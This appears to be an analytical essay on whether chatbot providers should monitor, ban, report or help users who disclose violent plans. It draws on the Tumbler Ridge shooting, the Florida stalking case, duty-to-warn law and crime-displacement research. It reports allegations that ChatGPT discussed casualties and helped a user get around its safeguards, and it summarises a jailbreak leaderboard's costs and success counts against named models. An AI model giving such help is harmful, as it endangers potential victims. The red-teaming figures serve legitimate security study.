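Some evidence suggests that dangerous people confide in chatbots. A threat-assessment specialist told Mother Jones (2026) about half a dozen recent cases in which technical information from a chatbot seemed to make insecure people feel powerful. A later Mother Jones article (2026) reports high-risk cases in which chatbots had encouraged users' violent plans and specialists intervened before any violence occurred. These are professionals' accounts of their most worrying cases, so they don't show how common such users are. It is also unclear whether the AI companies' monitoring uncovered the cases.

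A provider may be better than an attacker's friends at acting on what it learns. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases* describes German pupils who heard a threat but told nobody, because they doubted that the classmate could carry it out or thought that any attack was a long way off. A provider's reviewers can make the same misjudgements, but it is their job to pass serious cases on, and they aren't worried about betraying a friend.

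### Users who know about the monitoring

Attackers who don't want to be stopped have a reason to hide their plans from a provider. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 posted often on the social network Gab, but according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, he revealed his intent only about one minute before the attack. He was concerned about secrecy and had avoided stating violent intentions early enough for someone to act on them.

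Publicity about monitoring could make other attackers equally cautious. Suppose half of the 1,000 planners in the example stop discussing their plans or leave for another service, while everyone else behaves as before. Reviewers would then find 405 planners instead of 810, still among about 1,000 innocent people, and the planners' share of the final list would fall from 45% to 29%. In practice, some novelists and angry people would also say less, which would reduce the false alarms.

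This puts two uses of monitoring in conflict. A provider can deter a curious teenager by making detection seem likely, but it has a better chance of detecting a committed attacker if users forget that anyone is watching. Keeping the monitoring secret would be dishonest, and it would fail anyway once chat logs appeared in court. Still, many people, especially those in distress, may keep confiding in a chatbot even after reading that staff might see the conversation. The lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues were careless about secrecy even though talking could have landed them in prison.

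How the provider responds may also affect what people reveal. Peterson and colleagues argue that leakage is mostly a cry for help and that a bad response will discourage people from speaking up again. They found that shooters who had received counselling had about seven times the odds of leaking, and they found no association with fame-seeking after adjusting for other factors. The evidence against fame-seeking is weak because only 12 of the 170 shooters had a recorded fame-seeking motive, and eight of those leaked. The cry-for-help explanation fits the suicidal shooters better, and a provider should particularly want such people to keep talking.

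### The privacy of everyone else

The civil-liberties objection is that monitoring takes privacy from a great many people to find very few planners. In the example, reviewers read the private chats of about 111 innocent people for every planner the detector catches. Automated systems process the chats of far more people. By comparison, OpenAI reports that governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026.

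People who write about violence, have violent thoughts they will never act on or are trying to understand an assault they suffered are much more likely than people who ask for recipes to have a stranger read their chats. Some of them will stop asking for help. A lawyer quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck points out that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist, a parent or a friend, without realising where that information could end up.

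Jenin Younes, an American civil-liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera (in the article republished by the Dominican Republic Post) that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far" for her. She also said it was hard to dismiss the concern that AI gives people information that could help them commit mass violence. Her objection is strongest against compulsory monitoring, because a user who dislikes one company's voluntary monitoring can choose another service, but under a legal duty the only alternative would be a model on the user's own computer.

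Marple wants lawmakers to require AI companies to report suspicious activity, as banks must, and thinks the police should decide which threats are credible. He argues that companies are reluctant to hand over evidence that makes their products look bad. Zadig thinks a company has an ethical obligation to act on a threat it finds, but he opposes a legal duty. He thinks such a duty could turn companies into agents of the government and their investigations into unreasonable searches, which the US Constitution forbids.

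A law could avoid part of Zadig's objection by requiring companies to report the threats they find without requiring them to search, as US law already does for child sexual abuse material. But a company that wanted to make fewer reports could then look less carefully. The comparison with banks is also limited, because a suspicious payment reveals much less about a person than months of conversation. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns in The Star that more reports could overwhelm the police, who can do little with a report that is not "timely, relevant and actionable". If companies reported all 100,900 flagged users in the example to the police, officers would have to look into about 112 people to find each planner.

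A machine scanning a chat is less intrusive than a person reading it, and OpenAI restricts what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. This reduces the intrusion for most users but does little for the novelist whose chats a reviewer has read. Defenders of monitoring have a stronger reply, which is that a provider can limit human review to signs of serious violence and delete the records of people it clears. Independent auditors could then check how many innocent people's chats the staff read for each real threat they found. Many people would probably accept 100 to prevent a massacre, but far fewer would accept 100,000.

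## Should a company ban, report or help a user it has flagged?

When a reviewer decides that a flagged user may be dangerous, the company can close the account, tell the police, try to get the person help, or keep watching. In June 2025, OpenAI closed one such account without telling the police, and about eight months later its owner killed eight people. In 2026, OpenAI reported a man who had described plans to kill his former girlfriend, and police arrested him. These cases are the most detailed public evidence about what each response involves, but two cases are too few to show which works better on average.

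### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI noticed the first account because of conversations about gun violence. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then considered both a ban and a report to the police. OpenAI banned the user for breaking its rules but did not report them because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its test for a report at the time.

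On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker then killed five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school, and died by suicide. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account that its system for finding returning banned users had not detected. OpenAI shared the account with the police.

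Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24. Two days later, O'Leary promised them a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, more local helplines and periodic reviews of the thresholds for flagging violence. These commitments were voluntary. Omid (2026) reports in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, later called for strong national safeguards.

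In April, the local newspaper Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published a letter in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. A spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the letter was genuine.

Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman. British Columbia filed a separate suit in San Francisco on September 21. The province wants money for the costs of the attack, including a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

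The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. But according to Fortune's summary of earlier Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees debated the question and decided against a report. A looser rule might have changed the outcome if the employees were applying a strict one, but if leaders overruled them, OpenAI also needs to change who makes the decision.

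Three days after the province sued, the magazine Mother Jones published a much more detailed account of the chats. Its reporter, Mark Follman, said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). The Mother Jones article does not disclose its sources (Brandon Sun, 2026, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*).

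According to Follman, the two accounts contained long violent fantasies, discussions of weapons and talk of becoming notorious. ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage, but it allegedly also discussed possible casualties and helped the user get around its safeguards. He reports that the last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of school shootings.

| Claim | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
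| OpenAI banned the first account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | OpenAI |
| The attacker used a second account | OpenAI |
| Some safety staff wanted to tell the police | The Wall Street Journal and British Columbia's lawsuit |
| Altman and other leaders overruled them | British Columbia's lawsuit, citing whistleblowers |
| ChatGPT discussed casualties and helped the user get around safeguards | Mother Jones, from undisclosed sources |
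| OpenAI's systems flagged the second account before the attack | Nobody has said publicly, and OpenAI did not answer Follman's questions |

Mother Jones may be right about all of this. The police have at least the second account and can check its claims, but Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that, according to Sharma, OpenAI refused to give the chat history to the provincial government. The confirmed facts show that the ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. Whether a report would have prevented the shooting is still unknown, because we don't know what the police would have found in June or what they could legally have done about it.

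### The Florida case

The fullest account of the Florida case is 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship. He described where the woman often went and his jealousy of other men around her. He soon wrote about rape, murder and killing himself afterwards, and said he would kill her by the end of the month.

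OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages. By then he was also threatening her family. An officer who read the messages saw signs of rehearsal and planning.

Police then checked on the woman, who was 21. She told them she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react. He had kept contacting her from numbers generated by apps, and she had saved screenshots of many threatening and abusive messages. Police arrested him the same month.

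In August, he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. He faced up to 25 years in prison, but under the plea deal he received eight years' probation and no prison term. The deal also included two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The court withheld a formal judgment of guilt, so he avoided a felony conviction, although CNN Chile (in *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*) and some other news outlets reported that he had been convicted.

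We can't know whether he would have killed her. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says the report "plausibly prevented harm", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

The police had unusually good information. The messages pointed to one woman, and she had her own evidence that he had been stalking her, which was already a crime. A report about someone who fantasises about shooting strangers gives the police much less to check, and often no crime to charge.

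### What a ban does

A ban takes away one account. How much that matters to the user depends on why they wanted the account. The provider loses whatever the user would have revealed by continuing to use it.

| Misuser | Probable effect of a ban | What the provider stops seeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudster | Interrupts the income and adds the cost of replacing accounts | Little of importance, since the same scam can be recognisable on the next account |
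| Curious user | Ends the game for many, while a few return for the challenge | Mostly harmless experiments |
| Person in a passing rage or despair | Breaks up a conversation that may be making things worse, but can also leave them alone in a crisis | Whether the crisis passes, and any chance to offer help |
| Person with a settled grievance or ideology | Causes a short delay | Possibly the clearest evidence anyone has of the plan |

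A simple calculation shows when the loss of sight matters most. Let g be the share of planners who give up their attack because of a ban. Let m be the chance that continued watching would reveal enough for the police to stop an attack in time, and n the same chance after a ban, for example because the provider finds a second account. Watching stops a share m of attacks, and banning stops g + (1 − g)n. Banning is better if

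g > (m − n) / (1 − n)

Suppose that m is 30% and n is 10%. Banning then stops more attacks than watching if more than 22% of planners give up. In a group of impulsive users, half might give up, so bans would stop 55% of attacks, compared with 30% for watching. If only 2% of committed attackers give up, bans would stop about 12% of their attacks.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm a chatbot could do while the provider watches, such as giving the user better advice or feeding their anger. A provider that keeps serving a likely killer in the hope of learning more also risks other people's lives, and its staff have no power to search a house or protect a victim.

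Reporting a user to the police largely removes this dilemma, because the police can start investigating before the ban alerts the user. If the company thinks a user may kill someone, a ban without a report is therefore usually the worst combination. It alerts the user and ends the company's ability to monitor them, without passing the case to anyone else. A ban alone makes much more sense for a fraudster or a hobbyist, and OpenAI lets users appeal, so a wrongly banned novelist can try to regain access.

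### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI has loosened its rule for reporting users to the police. Under an earlier version described by Gizmodo, human reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. In the Tumbler Ridge case, they looked for "credible and imminent planning". The current test, cited in O'Leary's letter of February 2026, is an "imminent and credible risk", which a user can meet without naming a target, weapon or date.

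O'Leary writes that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. But the attack came eight months later, which few people would call imminent. Either the account contained signs of a more immediate danger or OpenAI now interprets "imminent" very broadly. We can't tell which from the public wording of the rule, so that wording is a poor guide to what the company will report.

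OpenAI had also begun revising its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, and some of the changes may have come before the shooting. A company that loosens its criteria for reporting users should apply the new criteria to accounts it has recently banned for violence. Otherwise, people it narrowly decided not to report will stay unreported unless they attract attention again.

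OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose the figure for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, the number of arrests, or the number of users or conversations from which the referrals came. The total alone therefore doesn't show how readily OpenAI reports users. It would be about half of the serious cases if staff had investigated 400, but only one in 200 if they had investigated 40,000.

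The number of investigations would not be enough to judge the policy either. If 150 of the 200 people were planning violence, the referrals would be very accurate, but if only 20 were, the police would have investigated 180 people who were not. OpenAI would also have to disclose how many users it flagged, chose not to report and later learned had attacked someone, as happened in Tumbler Ridge, because a count of referrals leaves those cases out.

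OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, so OpenAI probably now contacts the authorities about violence far more often than they contact it in an emergency. It sends roughly 300 times as many reports to the US child-protection tip line as it sends to the authorities about violence. The child-protection reports often concern an image that is itself illegal, whereas reporting future violence requires predicting what a user will do.

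OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Its post supports this with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a man in Brazil who denies guilt. Because the company chose these two cases, they are weak evidence about the other 200.

### Assessing and managing a threat

Threat assessment offers more choices than ignoring a person or sending the police. A team, often including police, mental health staff and someone from the person's school or workplace, works out whether the person is moving towards violence. It then manages the case, for example by arranging treatment, talking to the family, removing access to weapons and checking on the person later.

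The best experiment was done in schools. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012), in *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines*, randomly assigned 40 schools either to train staff in threat assessment or to wait. They followed 201 students who had made threats. Students at schools with trained staff were more likely to receive counselling and a parent meeting, and less likely to be suspended for a long time or transferred to another school.

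A long suspension is a school's closest equivalent to an account ban, so the trial shows that a structured process can replace some exclusions with help. Shootings are far too rare for a trial of 201 students to show whether the process prevents them. Schools also know their pupils' names, friends and parents, while an AI company may know little more than a user's email address.

The evidence for adults is weaker. In Britain, police and mental health staff jointly run a centre for people fixated on public figures. *Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment and Management Unit* (James and Farnham, 2016) found fewer worrying communications and police contacts after the centre intervened than before. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, since people tend to come to the centre's attention when their behaviour is at its worst.

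Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, want AI companies to adopt something similar. Their report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, warns that in the most serious cases a ban with no further step may amount to "harm deferral rather than harm reduction". They propose that companies have:

- written criteria for escalating a case, with a clearly responsible decision-maker
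- a record of how staff assessed each risky conversation
- ways to calm users or refer them for support before the danger is imminent
- advice from specialists in mental health and safeguarding, with oversight by senior managers

They also want a law that defines when a company must or may report a credible and imminent threat, and that limits how much data the company hands over.

The record-keeping proposal is cheap and would have helped after Tumbler Ridge, because people still disagree about who decided not to call the police. Earlier support could matter more, because most angry users will never meet a test of imminent danger. But it is harder to provide, since somebody has to pay for the counsellors and users can ignore them.

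ISD analysts collected about 1,800 responses from ten chatbots to prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For the mainstream systems, the average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations continued. Claude was the only model that consistently de-escalated them. The rise in risk is a good reason to intervene early in a long conversation, but the study assessed only the chatbots' answers and did not test whether a ban, a referral or an offer of support changes what a real person does.

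OpenAI already has some ways to alert people close to a user. It may notify the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress, if they have linked their accounts. In April 2026, it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact for it to notify when they may need support. These tools are mainly for users in distress, but many mass shooters were also suicidal, so the tools could reach some users who are dangerous to others. Staff would need to choose carefully whom to contact, because a relative may be a target, as the attacker's mother was in Tumbler Ridge.

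### A therapist's duty to warn

Therapists have faced the same choice for decades. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, a woman who had rejected him. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The student stopped going to therapy, and nobody warned Tarasoff. He killed her about two months later.

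Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that therapists have a duty to take reasonable care to protect someone if they conclude, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. This may mean warning the intended victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient had made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

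The Florida case would fit this narrower rule well, since the man threatened a particular woman. A law copied from California's might not have required a report in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI has not said that the conversations it saw in June 2025 identified a victim. Lawmakers who want to prevent school shootings would need a duty that also covers threats against a place or a group, but that duty would catch more people who are only venting.

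Dukić and colleagues think lawmakers can learn from the clinical rules but should not simply apply them to AI companies. That seems right, because a therapist can ask a patient what they mean, see them again next week and sometimes arrange hospital care, while an AI company's reviewer reads text from one of hundreds of millions of users and may not know whether it is fiction. This difference is another reason to limit any duty to threats that reviewers have already found.

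The psychologist in the Tarasoff case contacted the police, but his report didn't protect Tatiana Tarasoff. The police dealt with it in a single conversation, nobody warned her, and the patient stopped seeing the psychologist, who knew most about the danger. An AI company could fail in the same way if it sent the FBI a transcript, closed the account and considered the matter finished. It should at least pass on whatever could identify the victim and answer investigators' later questions.

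A legal duty may also cause harm. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states before and after they adopted mandatory duties to warn, and estimated that the duties increased homicides by 5%. One possible reason is that patients stop confiding in therapists, or that therapists avoid patients and subjects that could create liability. But only a small share of killers are in therapy, so the duties would need an enormous effect on those few patients to raise total homicides by 5%. Other changes in those states may explain part of the increase. The study is a reason to expect some harm from a broad duty, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

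### The case against reporting widely

In the Brazilian case, OpenAI reported a 36-year-old farmer, whose guilt is still in dispute, to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Authorities alleged that for about two months he had used the chatbot to plan the murder of his son, who was eight, and an attack on the police. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and banned him from approaching his son. The report may have saved the child if the farmer was planning the killing. Otherwise, he was detained and separated from his son because of a misunderstanding.

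His lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. The Florida police similarly received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Police and courts need both sides to judge what a message meant, because the replies might show that the user was writing a story with the chatbot, or that the chatbot had encouraged a threat the user would not otherwise have made. Sending both sides would also prevent any suspicion that the company had left out embarrassing replies.

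False reports multiply when a company lowers its threshold for referring users to the police. Suppose a company makes 200 referrals in a quarter and half concern people who pose no danger, so police investigate 100 people unnecessarily. If the company makes ten times as many referrals and only 10% are correct, police investigate 1,800 people unnecessarily. The company finds 200 dangerous people instead of 100, but police carry out 17 more unnecessary investigations for each additional dangerous person found. In some of these, armed officers will meet a person in a mental health crisis, which can end badly even when everyone means well.

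The police may also take longer to reach dangerous people. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, found that American police struggled to work out which of the many reports from the child-protection tip line were urgent. Companies often left out information that would have helped. Violence referrals are still few enough for officers to read each one properly, but a legal duty to report, with heavy penalties, could quickly change that by making companies report anything doubtful.

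Wider reporting may also make users more guarded, as publicity about monitoring may. Suppose a narrow policy leads police to 40% of the planners who reveal themselves to a chatbot, and a wide policy leads them to 60%. The wide policy will lead police to fewer planners if it makes more than a third of that group keep quiet, since 60% of the remaining two-thirds is 40% of the original group. People with violent thoughts but no plan might also stop seeking help.

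These objections are much stronger against reporting every violent fantasy than against reporting a man who names a woman and says he will kill her this month. A company should report a threat like his within hours and accept that some reports will be mistaken. For a user who writes admiringly about school shootings but shows no sign of preparing one, it could start by pausing the account, having a trained person talk to the user, and reviewing the case again a few weeks later. If it bans that user instead, it should look for any new account they open, because later messages may contain the evidence that was missing from the first.

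## Do blocked attackers switch to other models or methods?

A safeguard on one chatbot protects people only if the blocked user doesn't get the same help elsewhere. Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked offender shifts to another target, tool, time or method. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, when a safeguard also protects targets it doesn't cover. Burglars who hear about new alarms on one street may avoid the next street too, because they don't know which houses have them.

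### How often offenders switch

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that could be checked for displacement of crime or diffusion of benefits. Across 574 separate checks, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion in 27%. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved to other places with the crime prevented. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the measures were still worthwhile.

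The breakdown below comes from *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The rows add up to 572 checks rather than 574.

| What shifts or spreads | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
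| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Switching chatbots is most like a change of tactics, which only 49 of the checks examined. The totals for displacement and diffusion are nearly equal largely because of the geographic checks. Among the rest, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%, which is less encouraging for an AI company.

These percentages count checks rather than offenders, so they don't mean that a quarter of blocked offenders switched. *Appendix A*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, adds that the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" either effect, and that many of the studies had weak designs. Some displacement is also invisible, for example when a thief takes up internet fraud. The guide's examples include drug markets, street prostitution, cash-machine robberies and cheque fraud, but no ideological crimes. The review is good evidence that displacement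 isn't inevitable, but it doesn't reliably show how often committed attackers switch.

### Metal detectors at airports

Hijacking is a better test, because some hijackers had a political cause and others wanted money or a flight to Cuba. Hijackings of flights from US airports peaked at 39 in 1969. Early in 1973, US airports installed metal detectors, the government required police officers at passenger checkpoints, and Cuba and the United States agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. Only two hijackings of flights from US airports took place that year.

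Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, used a hazard model to analyse 826 hijacking attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985. The 1973 measures were associated with an estimated 63% fall in the risk of another hijacking without a terrorist motive (coefficient −0.996). For terrorist hijackings, the estimated fall was 47% (coefficient −0.644), but this result was not statistically significant.

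Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings, which is a stronger claim than their numbers justify. They had only 123 terrorist cases, compared with 700 others. The 95% interval for the terrorist estimate runs from a fall of 76% to a rise of 17%, which includes the 63% fall among the other hijackers. They acknowledge that the gap between the two groups only weakly supports the idea that terrorists respond less. They also couldn't separate the effect of metal detectors from that of the police officers or the Cuban agreement, because all three came within about a month of each other.

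Counting only hijackings would miss any switch to other attacks. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on several types of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Stronger embassy defences led to fewer sieges with hostages and, in the long run, more assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

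A 2006 meta-analysis of five airport security studies, summarised by CrimeSolutions, points the same way. On average, tighter security was associated with about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The change in the total was not significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they probably cover many of the same attacks and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. According to a Public Safety Canada summary, there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures.

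The number of attacks is also a crude measure of harm. A hijacking can endanger a hundred passengers, while an assassination may kill one person, so a switch from hijackings to assassinations could save lives even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Other switches could lead to more deaths. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports Sandler's conclusion that when attackers bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents, but the harm to people was greater.

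### Why some people switch and others stop

The two hijacking studies are consistent if we consider what each hijacker wanted. A man who wants a free trip to Cuba can't get there by kidnapping a diplomat, so when hijacking becomes too difficult he has little reason to commit another crime. A group that wants publicity for its cause can get it from a hijacking, a kidnapping or an assassination. If airport security prevents hijackings, the group can still use its members, weapons and money for the other two.

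A person can be insensitive to cost and still be unwilling to accept a substitute. In the earlier model, a blocked person switches if V₂ > wC₂, where V₂ is the value they expect from the next-best method and C₂ is its cost. A committed ideologue values almost any attack that advances the cause, so V₂ is nearly as high as V was for the first choice. For someone who wants one particular experience, V₂ may be close to zero even if V was very high. For example, most of the people in Britain who would have died by suicide using poisonous household gas don't seem to have died by another method after it was phased out.

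The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects offenders who want money to look for other crimes that pay about as well. It expects expressive offenders to be less likely to switch once their situation changes. Ideological attackers don't fit this division well, because they often use violence as a means to an end but are more committed than most thieves.

Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know, and even highly motivated ones need time to learn new skills. This normally protects distant or unfamiliar targets, but it protects them much less when a refused user can paste the same question into another chatbot. Boko Haram's factions already used six chatbots, so they hardly had to learn anything new when one refused. An angry teenager who has only used ChatGPT may not think of trying another service, or may assume that they all refuse. That would be a form of diffusion,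 but nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

### Four chatbots, two of them weak

A refused user can switch more easily if another capable model has weaker safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that two of four leading models did in July 2026. The tests, done for the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, covered five fields: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons.

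They tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one field. To save money, they first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per field, and ran the full set only for jailbreaks that passed two smaller tests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From the expert's choices | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
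| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The results were not equally weak in every field. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. None of the expert's choices worked on Grok 4.5 in biology either, although ten had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field tested. The technical results contradict this for biology, where the possible outcomes are perhaps the worst.

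### What $58 buys

The $58 is an average, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing its search spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 in total on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one and checking that it works reliably would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology.

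Which field looks weakest can depend on how the cost is estimated. On the simple average, cyberattacks were Grok 4.5's cheapest field to jailbreak, at $24. On the estimate for a first jailbreak, they were its most expensive field apart from biology, at $206. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies of each other, which the second method discounts. The ranking of the models is much more robust than any particular price.

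Timm and colleagues estimate a minimum search cost of about $14,200 for the two models that resisted every attempt. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about three in 1,000, and the minimum is the estimated cost of searching at that success rate. It applies only to attackers who search in the same way. A cleverer attacker could spend less, and one who copies a published jailbreak could spend almost nothing.

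These figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They cover model usage fees but not the labour of building the tools, the attacker's time or the cost of replacing banned accounts. A person with a grievance and $2,000 could afford either $58 or $278, so the difference would hardly matter to them. Their ability to do the technical work matters much more, and the dollar figures don't measure it.

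FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone build a weapon. Its automated grader judged whether an answer was specific and relevant. When staff checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the grader had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes. FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted jailbreaks, but some of those it did count may have produced confident but wrong answers.

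A result of "none found" also doesn't mean that none exists. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on June 30 after the problem was addressed. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later and deliberately left out some more powerful kinds of attack.

Newer models may also rank differently. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. Its current list, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks a newer xAI model, Grok 4.7 High, third. F5 uses a different method, so its scores can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, but they are a reason not to assume that the developer that was weakest in July is still the weakest.

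### Open-weight models, web searches and manuals

Even if every company fixed its chatbot, an attacker could switch to an open-weight model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported from testing at the UK's AI Security Institute that such models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Removing the safeguards altogether works even better, as the terrorism benchmark showed with two models that had their safeguards removed. F5 reported in August 2026 that the gap in capability between open and closed models was narrowing while the gap in security was not.

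Switching to an open-weight model still takes some effort. The user has to find a suitable model and either run it on a powerful enough computer or pay someone else to host it. This could deter a person who barely knows how to install software, but would be unlikely to deter a group with a technical unit. The provider also can't see what an attacker does after switching, so a refusal could make a dangerous person harder to find.

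Blocked attackers can still use web searches and printed manuals, which no AI company can withdraw. Those would have been enough for the Las Vegas bomber, but an attacker can't ask a manual why an attempt failed. Losing a chatbot's help should therefore matter most to inexperienced people who attempt something difficult.

### When a worse substitute is good enough

A safeguard can work even if blocked attackers often switch to other models or methods. Suppose 100 people want to carry out a difficult attack, and a leading chatbot's help would give each a 4% chance of success. Without safeguards, we would expect four successful attacks. The table gives the expected number if that chatbot always refuses, using invented figures for the alternatives.

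| What the 100 people do next | Chance of success for those who continue | Expected attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All find an equally helpful chatbot | 4% | 4 |
| 60 give up, and 40 find an equally helpful chatbot | 4% | 1.6 |
| All switch to a weaker open-weight model | 2% | 2 |
| All switch to web searches and manuals | 1% | 1 |

In the last row, nobody gives up, but the safeguard still prevents three out of four attacks. In general, the safeguard reduces harm whenever D × h is less than 1, where D is the share of people who switch and h is the expected harm from the substitute divided by the expected harm from the original plan. In the third row, D is 1 and h is 0.5, so harm falls by half.

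The danger is that h can be greater than 1. Someone who gives up on a complicated weapon that would almost certainly have failed may choose a simple one that works. A developer can't prevent this by helping with the complicated weapon, but it shouldn't count every abandoned plan as lives saved. The reduction in harm is also temporary if the substitute keeps improving. If a weaker open-weight model caught up with the leading chatbot, the number of attacks in the third row of the table would rise from two to four.

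### Is one company's safeguard pointless?

FAR.AI argues that a refused attacker is unlikely to give up and will probably try several models, so everyone's security depends greatly on the weakest ones. It doesn't conclude that refusing achieves nothing. Its tests showed that weak alternatives existed in July, but they didn't measure how many people would look for them.

Whether blocked attackers get help elsewhere depends on how persistently they search. Suppose there are four equally capable and equally popular chatbots, two that always help and two that always refuse. Users start with one at random. After each refusal, a casual user has a 10% chance of trying another chatbot, and a determined user has a 99% chance. About 53% of casual users and 99% of determined ones eventually get help.

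If one of the two weak companies fixes its safeguards, the casual users' success rate falls to 28%, about half of what it was, while the determined users' rate only falls from 99.3% to 98.5%. One company's improvement does almost nothing to stop determined users as long as an equally good alternative remains. If the last weak company also fixes its chatbot, both groups have to use something other than the four companies' chatbots, which may be much less helpful.

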